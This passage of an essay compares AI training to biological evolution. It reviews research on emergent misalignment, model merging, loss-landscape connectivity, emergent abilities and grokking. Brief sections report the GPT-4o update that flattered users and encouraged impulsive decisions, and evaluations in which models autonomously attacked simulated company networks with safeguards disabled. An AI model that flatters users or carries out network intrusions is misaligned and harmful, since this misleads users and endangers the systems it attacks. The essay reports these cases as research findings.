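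A separate question is whether the misalignment sets in abruptly or gradually. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a minimal adapter and found that the direction of the learned change turned sharply during a short stretch of training, which corresponded to a rapid change in behaviour. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch also found a rapid transition, but the behaviour changed later than the peak in the slope of the loss would suggest. A transition can be fast compared with the whole training run and still pass through intermediate rates of misaligned answers, so neither result means that one more training example turns a good model into a bad one.

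The amount of data is not a simple measure of the size of the change either. Betley and colleagues found much less misalignment when they used 500 different examples instead of 6,000 for the same number of training steps, so the variety of the data had its own effect. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes such reversals as common after fine-tuning on narrow data. A few hundred examples can therefore change behaviour a lot or a little, depending on what they contain and where the model starts.

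Training meant to have broad effects often has narrow ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The reverse happened with insecure code. Narrow effects suit a breeder who wants to adjust one behaviour at a time, but they also suggest that "character" may not be a single trait that training can raise or lower, much as the chin is not a unit of evolution. Developers seem unable to predict reliably how far a change will spread, which makes it hard to select for one trait while holding the others steady.

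### Updates that make some answers worse

An update that improves a model on average can still spoil answers that used to be right, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls negative flips. If accuracy on 100 questions rises from 80% to 82%, the update may have corrected two answers and spoiled none, or corrected ten and spoiled eight. Accuracy changes equally little in both cases, but a company that relies on the eight spoiled answers will notice a large difference. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 by training the new version to stay compatible with the old one.

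OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 shows how testing can miss a change in behaviour. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

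If that assessment is right, the changes interacted epistatically, and the update may have overshot in the way Fisher's model allows. A little more responsiveness to users is welcome, but several changes in that direction can together go too far. OpenAI did not publish how much the weights changed, so we cannot conclude from this case that a small step in weight space caused a large change in behaviour.

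It does show that a model can do well on capability tests while its behaviour gets worse. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI could undo the update within days because it still had an exact copy of the earlier version, whereas a biological population that has lost an old variant usually has to wait for it to arise again.

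## Whether good models are connected: paths between models and model merging

Experiments with noise and fine-tuning cover only the surroundings of a single trained model. Two good models trained separately might sit on different peaks, as in Wright's picture of a rugged landscape, or one might be able to change into the other bit by bit without getting worse on the way. Researchers test this by moving through weight space from one trained network to another and measuring the loss along the path.

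### Loss barriers

The simplest route is a straight line. If θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the weights of two networks with the same architecture, the network a fraction λ of the way from A to B has the weights (1 − λ)θ<sub>A</sub> + λθ<sub>B</sub>. Halfway along, every weight is the average of the two. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define the loss barrier as

max<sub>λ</sub> L((1 − λ)θ<sub>A</sub> + λθ<sub>B</sub>) − ½(L(θ<sub>A</sub>) + L(θ<sub>B</sub>))

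where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. The two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

A network with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² has two best settings, w = −1 and w = 1, both with a loss of 0. Between them the loss rises to 1 at w = 0, so the barrier has a height of 1. If we add a second weight v and change the loss to (w² + v² − 1)², the two solutions still exist at v = 0, and the straight line between them still crosses the same barrier. But the loss is now zero everywhere on the circle w² + v² = 1, so a path along the circle connects the two solutions without any rise in loss.

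Definitions of the barrier can give different results when one network is better than the other. Suppose the losses at the two ends are 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss falls steadily from the worse network to the better one. The formula above gives a barrier of 0.2 although the loss never rises along the path. Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two end losses instead, which gives zero. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss at each point with an average of the two end losses, weighted by the point's position on the path. The choice of definition hardly matters when the networks are about equally good, as they are in most of this research.

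### Curved paths between separately trained networks

The loss is usually high on the straight line between two separately trained networks, which for a long time suggested that good solutions were isolated. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image-recognition networks from different random starting weights. For one pair, the test error reached 90% halfway along the line, the same as random guessing among ten classes. They then replaced the line with two straight segments joined at a movable bend. At each training step, they picked a random point on the path and shifted the bend to lower the loss there. The error along the finished path was nearly constant.

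There are many such paths. Garipov and colleagues trained two between the same pair of networks, using different random seeds. The networks were 50 units apart, and the bends in the two paths were 29.6 units apart.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found flat paths using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, then adjusted each to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain, much as a stretched rubber band would settle into a mountain pass. The training loss along the finished chain was essentially level, though the test error rose slightly. Finding a path took about as much computation as training the network once. If one path leads from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose peak loss is no higher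 than the higher of the two peaks, so nine paths can connect ten networks.

Draxler and colleagues concluded that good solutions form a single connected region. They tested this on small photographs with fairly modern networks. Smaller networks behave differently. In earlier work that they describe, a network with three hidden neurons had high barriers between its solutions, and the barriers disappeared when the researchers added neurons. The second weight in the example above has the same effect because it allows a path around the barrier. Fisher expected roughly this of landscapes with many dimensions.

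### Straight lines between relatives

A curved path is hard to find, but a straight one often works for two models that descend from a common ancestor. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They found that the barrier on the straight line between the finished copies can be close to zero when the copies are made after a short period of shared training.

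Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model split much later in training than that, and Song and Zheng call shared pretraining the most important condition for joining language models by straight lines. Their bound helps explain why. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds κ and the two models are a distance d apart, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the average of their losses by at most κd²/8. Halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. The bound can be loose. In the one-weight example, κ is 8 and d is 2, so the bound is 4, but the actual barrier is 1.

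### Matching interchangeable neurons

The order of the neurons can also create a barrier. A network might have two hidden neurons, each of which passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. The first neuron multiplies both its input and its output by a weight of 1, and the second multiplies both by a weight of −1. For an input of 3, the first neuron contributes 3 and the second contributes nothing. For an input of −3, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes −3. So the network always returns its input. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network that does the same, but averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight 0, and so every output is 0 too.

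Ten neurons in one layer can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and large networks have thousands of neurons in each of many layers. So two separately trained networks will practically never have their neurons in matching order.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that straight lines would join separately trained networks once their neurons were in matching order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) presented algorithms that find such an order in seconds to minutes. They joined large image networks with no barrier, but could not do the same for narrow ones. Kiss and colleagues report that the successful networks were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design. In their own experiments, high barriers remained at the standard width and at twice that width, even after matching.

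Part of a remaining barrier can simply be a problem of scale. Song and Zheng describe work in which the internal signals of an averaged network had the wrong statistics, and rescaling them lowered the barrier. Such a mismatch is easy to correct and gives little evidence about whether good solutions are separate.

It is also unclear whether matching can join more than two networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence supports only the claim that, for any two networks, some reordering joins them. Nobody had shown that a single reordering of one network joins it to all the others at once. But the same reordering did keep two networks aligned throughout their training, and barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider.

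### Language models, image generators and optimizers

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering neurons. For example, one can rotate the signals that pass between layers and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads them, without changing any output. Theus and colleagues found that matching neurons alone left barriers between transformers. When they also used the other symmetries, they found the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between separately trained image transformers and between small GPT-2 language models.

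Li and Shen (2026) extended this to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They used gradient descent to find transformations that leave each model's outputs unchanged but lower the loss on the line between the two models. The table gives the barriers for two Pythia language models, with 160 million and one billion weights, and for a large image transformer.

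| Preparation | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | Image transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 4.60 | 6.47 |
| Matching similar weights | 6.04 | 4.75 | 6.48 |
| Learned transformation of one model (Theus and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Learned transformation of both models (Li and Shen) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

For a language model, a barrier of 4.60 means that perplexity rises about a hundredfold, while a barrier of 0.23 raises it by about a quarter. The straight line between the two billion-weight models is therefore nearly level, but only after considerable preparation. Li and Shen also report a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B than for a Pythia model of about the same size, so size alone does not determine the barrier. They suspect that differences in training data, starting weights or the course of training explain the gap. Their method requires two models with compatible architectures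 that split text into the same word fragments, so it does not apply to most pairs of rival commercial models.

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights. Even after alignment, straight lines between models had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced the barriers to 0.01 to 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two optimizers, the rules that turn the slope of the loss into changes in the weights. AdamW and Muon produce weights with recognisably different statistics, yet in GPT-2 models they found a bent path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution along which the loss stayed low. It was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and never above 3.55 at the points they report. But they also constructed a case with only two hidden neurons where the two optimizers settle in separate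 regions, and proved that every path between those regions reaches a loss of at least 0.5. Whether a path connects two solutions can therefore depend on the variation operator as well as the network, at least when the network is small.

Most of this research used networks that classify images or predict text. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, connected separately trained image generators, and separately trained models that match pictures with captions, without reordering any neurons. They moved some layers of one model slightly towards the other, retrained the result until its loss was low again, and repeated this many times. The search failed when they moved all layers at once, and also when they retrained with plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimizer. Some layers never quite reached the weights of the other model. The resulting path also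 omits the models right after each move, before retraining, which may have a high loss. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, also describe a smooth, bowl-like loss landscape around the solutions of networks that learn to satisfy equations from physics.

### Merging models

Developers use the straight lines between related models to merge them. They can fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights. The merged model can be more accurate and robust than the models it was made from, and it takes no more compute to run than one of them. Averaging works because the midpoint between the models stays in the low-loss region.

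Task arithmetic combines different skills. A developer subtracts a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a task vector. If a weight is 1.0 in the pretrained model, 1.3 after training on code and 0.9 after training on mathematics, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.3 and −0.1. Adding both to the pretrained weight gives 1.2.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses gradient descent to explain why adding task vectors can combine skills. After one step on task 1, the task vector is −ηg<sub>1</sub>, where g<sub>1</sub> is the slope of that task's loss at the pretrained weights and η is the learning rate. The task vector for task 2 is −ηg<sub>2</sub>. Their sum, −η(g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>), is exactly the step that gradient descent would take if it trained on both tasks together. With longer fine-tuning, the sum only approximates joint training, because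 after the first step the two tasks' gradients are computed at different weights. In genetic terms, adding task vectors works to the extent that there is little epistasis between the changes.

Researchers can use selection to choose how much of each model goes into a merge. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, did this with an evolutionary algorithm in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They wanted a model that could do mathematics in Japanese, and started with one Japanese model and two mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The algorithm generated sets of mixing ratios for the layers. The researchers built a model from each set and scored it on mathematics problems in Japanese, and the algorithm then generated new ratios close to the best ones. In another version, they left the weights unchanged and evolved the route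 that signals take through the parent models' layers.

| Model | Weights | Average of nine Japanese tests | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 7 billion | 66.1 | 29.6 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 7 billion | 60.1 | 38.8 |
| Abel (parent) | 7 billion | 56.5 | 28.0 |
| Evolved mixture of weights | 7 billion | 70.5 | 50.0 |
| Evolved route through layers | 10 billion | 53.2 | 30.0 |
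| Both methods | 10 billion | 66.2 | 40.0 |
| Swallow 70B (not merged) | 70 billion | 71.5 | 45.2 |

The mixture of weights beat its best parent by 11 points in mathematics, and its average score came close to that of a model ten times its size. The evolved route through the layers did worse on average than any of the parents, although selection produced it too. When the weights of related models are mixed, each layer still works with layers similar to those it was trained with, whereas a new route gives layers inputs they never received in training.

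This is a good demonstration that mixing ratios form a landscape one can climb. It is a weaker example of Darwinian evolution, because the algorithm searched a small space of recipes and the merged models did not become parents of later ones. Every recipe started from the same three models, and most of the ability came from how those models had been fine-tuned.

Later work at Sakana AI is closer to a breeding population. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), Abrantes, Lange and Tang kept an archive of models in which successful offspring could become parents. Models had to share a limited reward for each training example, so one that solved examples the others got wrong could survive with a mediocre total score. The method also favoured a second parent that was strong where the first was weak. It merged specialised language and image models, and it also evolved classifiers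 of handwritten digits from scratch that were about as good as those of a standard evolutionary algorithm. Classifying digits is an easy task, but in that experiment selection started with poor models instead of combining skills that models had already learned.

Testing the candidates takes most of the computation. Crisostomi's MERGE³ cut this by a factor of up to 50 with a technique from school exam design that estimates ability from a small number of well-chosen questions. However, a shorter test can make small differences between candidates harder to detect, and selection can only act on differences that show up in the score.

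### Failed merges and unfit hybrids

Averaging two unrelated models usually produces a useless one, which seems similar to what happens in crosses between distant species. Biologists explain many unfit hybrids by incompatibilities between genes. Suppose a population with the gene versions a and b splits in two, and one branch acquires A while the other acquires B. Both Ab and aB are healthy, because each new version spread among carriers of the old version of the other gene. But A and B have never occurred together, so a hybrid that inherits both may be sick or infertile.

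The averaged network that always outputs 0 failed because its parents' neurons were in different orders. The parents computed exactly the same function, so what they had learned didn't conflict. Some closely related populations have the same genes in a different order along their chromosomes, and their hybrids can be healthy but partly sterile because the chromosomes don't pair properly. This is the better comparison for unrelated networks. Reordering the neurons can fix this kind of failure, but not a real conflict between A and B.

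Merging related models can still cause conflicts. Two models fine-tuned from one ancestor have matching neurons, but training on one task may push some weights in a direction that harms the other. Crisostomi reduces this interference by breaking each layer's changes into a few main directions and making the directions for different tasks overlap less. Crisostomi also finds that skill at a task is not the same as suitability for merging. One possible reason, based on the gradient explanation, is that the longer each parent trains alone, the less its task vector resembles a single step from the shared starting point. Similarly, long separation gives two populations more chances to acquire incompatible genes.

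Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. One might recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass around it. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites evidence that two models may rely on different attributes of the data when no low-loss straight line joins them. If so, a barrier between two models can indicate that they behave differently, even when they score equally well.

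Merging many models at once is even harder than merging two. The average of several good networks may not be good, just as the average of three points spread around a circle lies inside the circle, not on it. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises Git Re-Basin's method for many models because it aligns each network with the average of the others. The paper proposes merging models in pairs, so that eight models become one after three rounds.

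### Neutral networks and holey landscapes

Biologists met the problem of connected solutions long before computer scientists did. In *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space* (1970), John Maynard Smith compared proteins to words in a game where the player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a real word:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

He argued that if evolution changes proteins one unit at a time, working proteins must form a connected network too. This requires them to have, on average, more than one working neighbour. Biologists call such a network a neutral network when all its variants are equally fit. A population can wander through a neutral network by chance without crossing a valley.

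Sergey Gavrilets showed in the 1990s how easily this condition holds when there are many genes. Suppose there are 1,000 genes with two versions each, and one combination in 500, at random, is viable. Every combination has 1,000 neighbours, so a viable one has two viable neighbours on average, which is enough to connect viable combinations across much of the space. Gavrilets called such landscapes holey because they are mostly level, with holes where the unfit combinations are. Two populations can drift apart around a hole without either becoming less fit, and if they later meet, their hybrids may be unfit.

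The circle of zero loss around a bad centre is a small example of a holey landscape, and the low-loss region of a large network seems to resemble one too. The region is extensive and connected, but a straight line between two of its points often passes through a hole. This explains why so many merges fail even though level paths run throughout the region.

Unlike gene combinations, weights vary continuously, so one can't count a network's neighbours as Gavrilets did for genes. Researchers have also traced only some paths between trained networks, not the region as a whole. Some neutral changes only relabel the network, for example by reordering its neurons, but Garipov and colleagues showed that others do more. A network partway along one of their curves made different mistakes from the network at its end, so averaging the two networks' predictions reduced errors. From about 40% of the way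 along, the gain was as large as from combining the two original networks.

Neutral networks can also help populations reach higher fitness. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype–phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, studied computer models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein assembly. They assigned fitness to the shapes at random, which would make a landscape without neutral networks very rugged. Yet from almost any shape there was a path to the fittest one on which fitness never fell, because a population could move through a neutral network without losing fitness until it was one mutation away from a fitter shape. They also simulated evolution between real RNA sequences and found that populations were likely to use such paths.

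### What a level path offers selection

If something similar held for AI models, connections between solutions would help gradual evolution. But the mode connectivity studies show less than Greenbury and colleagues did, because they connect two good networks that perform about equally well. All the models along a level path are equally successful, so a population could move along it only by chance, not by selection, and would be no better off at the far end.

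The wandering would be useful if it led to places from which the network could improve. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. Suppose we duplicate a neuron whose outgoing weight is 6. The two copies can have outgoing weights of 3 and 3, 1 and 5, or −2 and 8 without changing the function the network computes. In one of the networks they studied, small disturbances died away as long as both copies' weights had the same sign as the original. When one had the opposite sign, the disturbed network moved to a different and better solution. So a change that did nothing by itself could make it possible to reduce the loss, much like the spare resistance gene in bacteria.

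Martinelli and colleagues also warn that some regions only look level. They found channels along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, while some weights grow without limit. A careful optimizer can follow such a channel, but selection among copies that take a test of a few hundred questions almost certainly can't, because the differences between copies would be far smaller than the noise in their scores.

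There is some direct evidence that a good network can improve by moving slightly towards another. After matching the neurons of two image networks, Kiss and colleagues moved one network's weights a tenth of the way towards the other's. At 16 times the standard width, its test accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction barely changed accuracy, and moving towards the other network without matching the neurons lowered it slightly. The gain was much larger, about 1.5 points, in networks from which the researchers had deleted 95% of the weights. Accuracy then fell again towards the midpoint. Another good network is therefore a useful guide for a small step, but these results do not show a series of successive improvements.

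Random variation may be unable to follow a path even when it leads somewhere useful. Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues used the slope of the loss to find their paths, and they knew the destination in advance. If two networks with a million weights each are 50 units apart, and each random change is one unit long, only about a thousandth of each change is along the direction from one network to the other. Without selection, that movement is as often backwards as forwards, so it would take about 2.5 billion changes to move a network 50 units in that direction. By then, sideways movement could easily have taken it out of the low-loss region.

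*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how different the two kinds of search can be in grokking, a form of delayed learning. The barrier on the lowest path out of a poor solution was only about 0.003, but the effective barrier, calculated from how long networks took to escape with the help of training noise, was far higher. A network moving at random is unlikely to come across the lowest path, so that path does little to help it escape.

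This objection is limited because evolution doesn't need to reach a particular model. Any better model will do, and in a space with so many dimensions there may be plenty of them nearby. The difficulty of finding one given path is therefore weak evidence that random variation would get stuck. But it does mean that when an optimizer finds a level path, we can't infer that a population of randomly varying models could have taken it. That inference is safer for populations whose variation comes from fine-tuning and merging. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss, and merging jumps directly to points between existing models, so both can use connections that random variation would rarely find.

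Average performance that stays level along a path can also hide large changes in behaviour. Along Zhang and colleagues' path from AdamW to Muon, the loss on the kind of text used in training stayed almost constant, but intermediate models did better than expected on other kinds of text. In a market that used the models for those other kinds of text, success would therefore vary along the path. The networks that Draxler and colleagues joined had at most 70% of their errors in common, so replacing one with another would cause many negative flips even though the score would hardly change.

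## Whether sudden gains in capability are breaks in the landscape

Along a level path between two models, the score stays the same while the models change. But as developers make a model steadily larger or train it for longer, its score on some task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly. If a small change to a model caused such a rise, the fitness landscape would have a break there, and no series of small gains would lead up to it.

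### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of sudden gains in capability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, even as training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) grew by several orders of magnitude. The score jumped in the version with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion.

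Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault. But Google later did better than chance by building a larger model of the same general design, PaLM.

Some training techniques also went from harmful to helpful as models grew. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions worsened models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Geneticists would call this sign epistasis, because whether one change helps or harms depends on another. But the size needed can vary. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds too.

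In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came largely from how researchers score the tests. If a test gives no credit until the whole answer is right, a model can improve a lot before its score rises. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found that, on six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought scoring explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the model size at which the score would jump.

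### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps. Its chance of finishing the task is then the success rate per step raised to the 30th power. The last column gives the negative logarithm of that chance, which is how a typical loss function would measure the same performance.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing | Loss on the whole task |
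|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 21.5% | 1.5 |
| 97% | 40.1% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 74.0% | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 97.0% | 0.03 |

Increasing success per step from 90% to 99% raises the completion rate from about 4% to 74%. Someone who looked only at completed tasks might think the model had gained a new ability, when it had only become more reliable at each step. The loss, by contrast, falls by more than half as success per step rises from 80% to 90%, while the completion rate hardly changes.

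All-or-nothing scoring also makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose that on a 30-step task, one model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and another 91%. Testers need about 1,400 attempts by each model for the expected difference in completion rates to be twice its standard error. If they can score every step separately, they need only about 230.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows something similar in practice. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average, 38% more, but finished in three of its ten attempts.

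Some steps were probably harder than others. If all the steps had been equally hard and each attempt had ended at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would have finished about 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps about 46%. Both models finished less often than that, which would happen if the late steps were harder than the early ones, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each, so researchers can compare models that never finish.

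### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Other jumps remain when researchers change the metric. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers reliably and others mostly failing.

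To check whether scoring caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the largest loss on any single piece of the answer, which changes continuously and has no threshold. The runs still formed two groups.

The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually. Suppose failed runs score 0 and successful ones score 90, and a larger model raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 36 to 54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. Researchers who train one model of each size may see a jump, no change or a fall, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size. No network with a single layer could add the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers.

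They found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced its final layers with random weights 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the data consisted of questions, nearly all versions failed. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. A model three times larger did not split at 10%. The loss also showed two groups, but the breakthrough was modest, because much of the difference between them was whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

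*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that sharp gains also occur at random moments during training. It followed ten runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models. The gains came when a model learned which parts of its input to attend to for a particular task. These results are closer to a test of continuity than comparisons between finished models, because each version in a training run descends directly from the one before it.

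A new seed changes every starting weight, which is a very large change in weight space. It counts as no change in design space because the architecture, data and settings stay the same. The split between seeds is therefore not evidence that tiny changes to a trained network's weights make it lose the ability to add.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tests a smaller change. Its image models started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples in different orders. In two setups, most of the five runs did well on unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse. Frankle and colleagues' networks also differed only in the order of their data, and performance stayed level along the straight lines between their weights, but that research measured performance on familiar kinds of images. Perhaps a landscape can be smooth for familiar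 data and split for unfamiliar data.

For selection among designs, this variation lowers Godfrey-Smith's S, as the noise between training runs did in White and colleagues' experiment. That noise was small, but here luck can decide whether a model has an ability at all. The luck is also heritable, because a developer can copy the weights of a lucky run exactly and every copy will have the ability, whereas an animal that escapes a lightning strike can't pass its luck on to its offspring. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success.

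### Grokking

The best-known sudden gain during training is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained a small transformer on half of the possible sums in addition modulo 97, where counting starts again from 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 = 13. The network soon answered all of those sums correctly but did poorly on the rest, as if it had only memorized the answers. Much later in training, it began to get the unseen sums right too. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the delay, because the loss on the unseen sums also stayed high for a long time.

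*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) explains the delay in terms of mode connectivity. Networks that do well on the training sums occupy one region of weight space, and those that do well on the unseen sums occupy another that only partly overlaps it. Training first brings the network into a part of the first region outside the overlap, and the network may then drift into the overlap.

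The network keeps changing because the loss can still fall after accuracy on the training sums reaches 100%. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 on that sum, and at 99.9% the loss is 0.001. If selection compared networks only by how many training sums they got right, it could not favor one over another at this stage, because all of them would have the same score.

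Tian and colleagues tested their account by changing only which sums went into the training set, which still held about half of the 9,409 sums. They kept each sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, together, either both in the training set or both held out. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, the network never learned the held-out sums. As they divided more mirror pairs between the two sets, grokking gradually came back.

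The new split gave the network fewer distinct sums to learn from. If order doesn't matter, there are 4,753 sums in total. A random half of the full table covers about 3,500 of them, because it usually includes at least one of each sum's two mirror images, but the mirrored split covers only about 2,400. So the experiment shows that the choice of data can determine whether grokking happens at all. It supports the account of overlapping regions less directly, because Tian and colleagues could not measure the regions' size and inferred how well the regions overlapped from the training results.

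On this account, grokking need not involve a barrier. Tian and colleagues joined pairs of networks trained on this task by paths along which accuracy never fell below 99.85%, which suggests that good solutions are connected. The study of escape from metastable phases instead described grokking as a network crossing a low barrier. In both accounts, the weights change in small steps while performance on unseen data goes from poor to nearly perfect, so for at least part of the path, small changes in weights bring large changes in behaviour.

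Grokking may be rare. It depends on having little data relative to the size of the network, and Tian and colleagues regard it as a warning sign that the data are insufficient. When they trained networks on larger tables of a different operation, x<sup>y</sup>, fewer settings led to memorization, until none did. Settings where the network learned seen and unseen answers at the same time appeared and became more common.

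### From no successes to every attempt

In December 2026, AISI reported a much larger jump on a harder network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

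AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network, according to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If all three models had this advantage, it does not explain why only two succeeded. But having fewer steps made the attack easier to finish, so the Astra models might not have succeeded every time without it. AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

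The gap was smaller, though still large, on tests with a wider range of difficulty. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On one set of complete attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% to 59%. On challenges against real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenges at the elite level.

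A pass rate also can't show further improvement once a model is good enough to pass every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A steady trend across many tasks

Averages over many tasks rise more steadily. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human would take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

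A steady trend of this kind can still look like a jump on any one task. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of work. If H is its time horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length T is

2<sup>−T/H</sup>

A model finishes the task 6% of the time when its horizon is a quarter of the task's length, half the time when the two are equal, and 84% of the time when the horizon is four times as long. Going from 6% to 84% takes four doublings, or a little over 14 months at METR's rate. Someone who tested only one model at the start of that period and one at the end would see a model that almost always fails replaced by one that usually succeeds.

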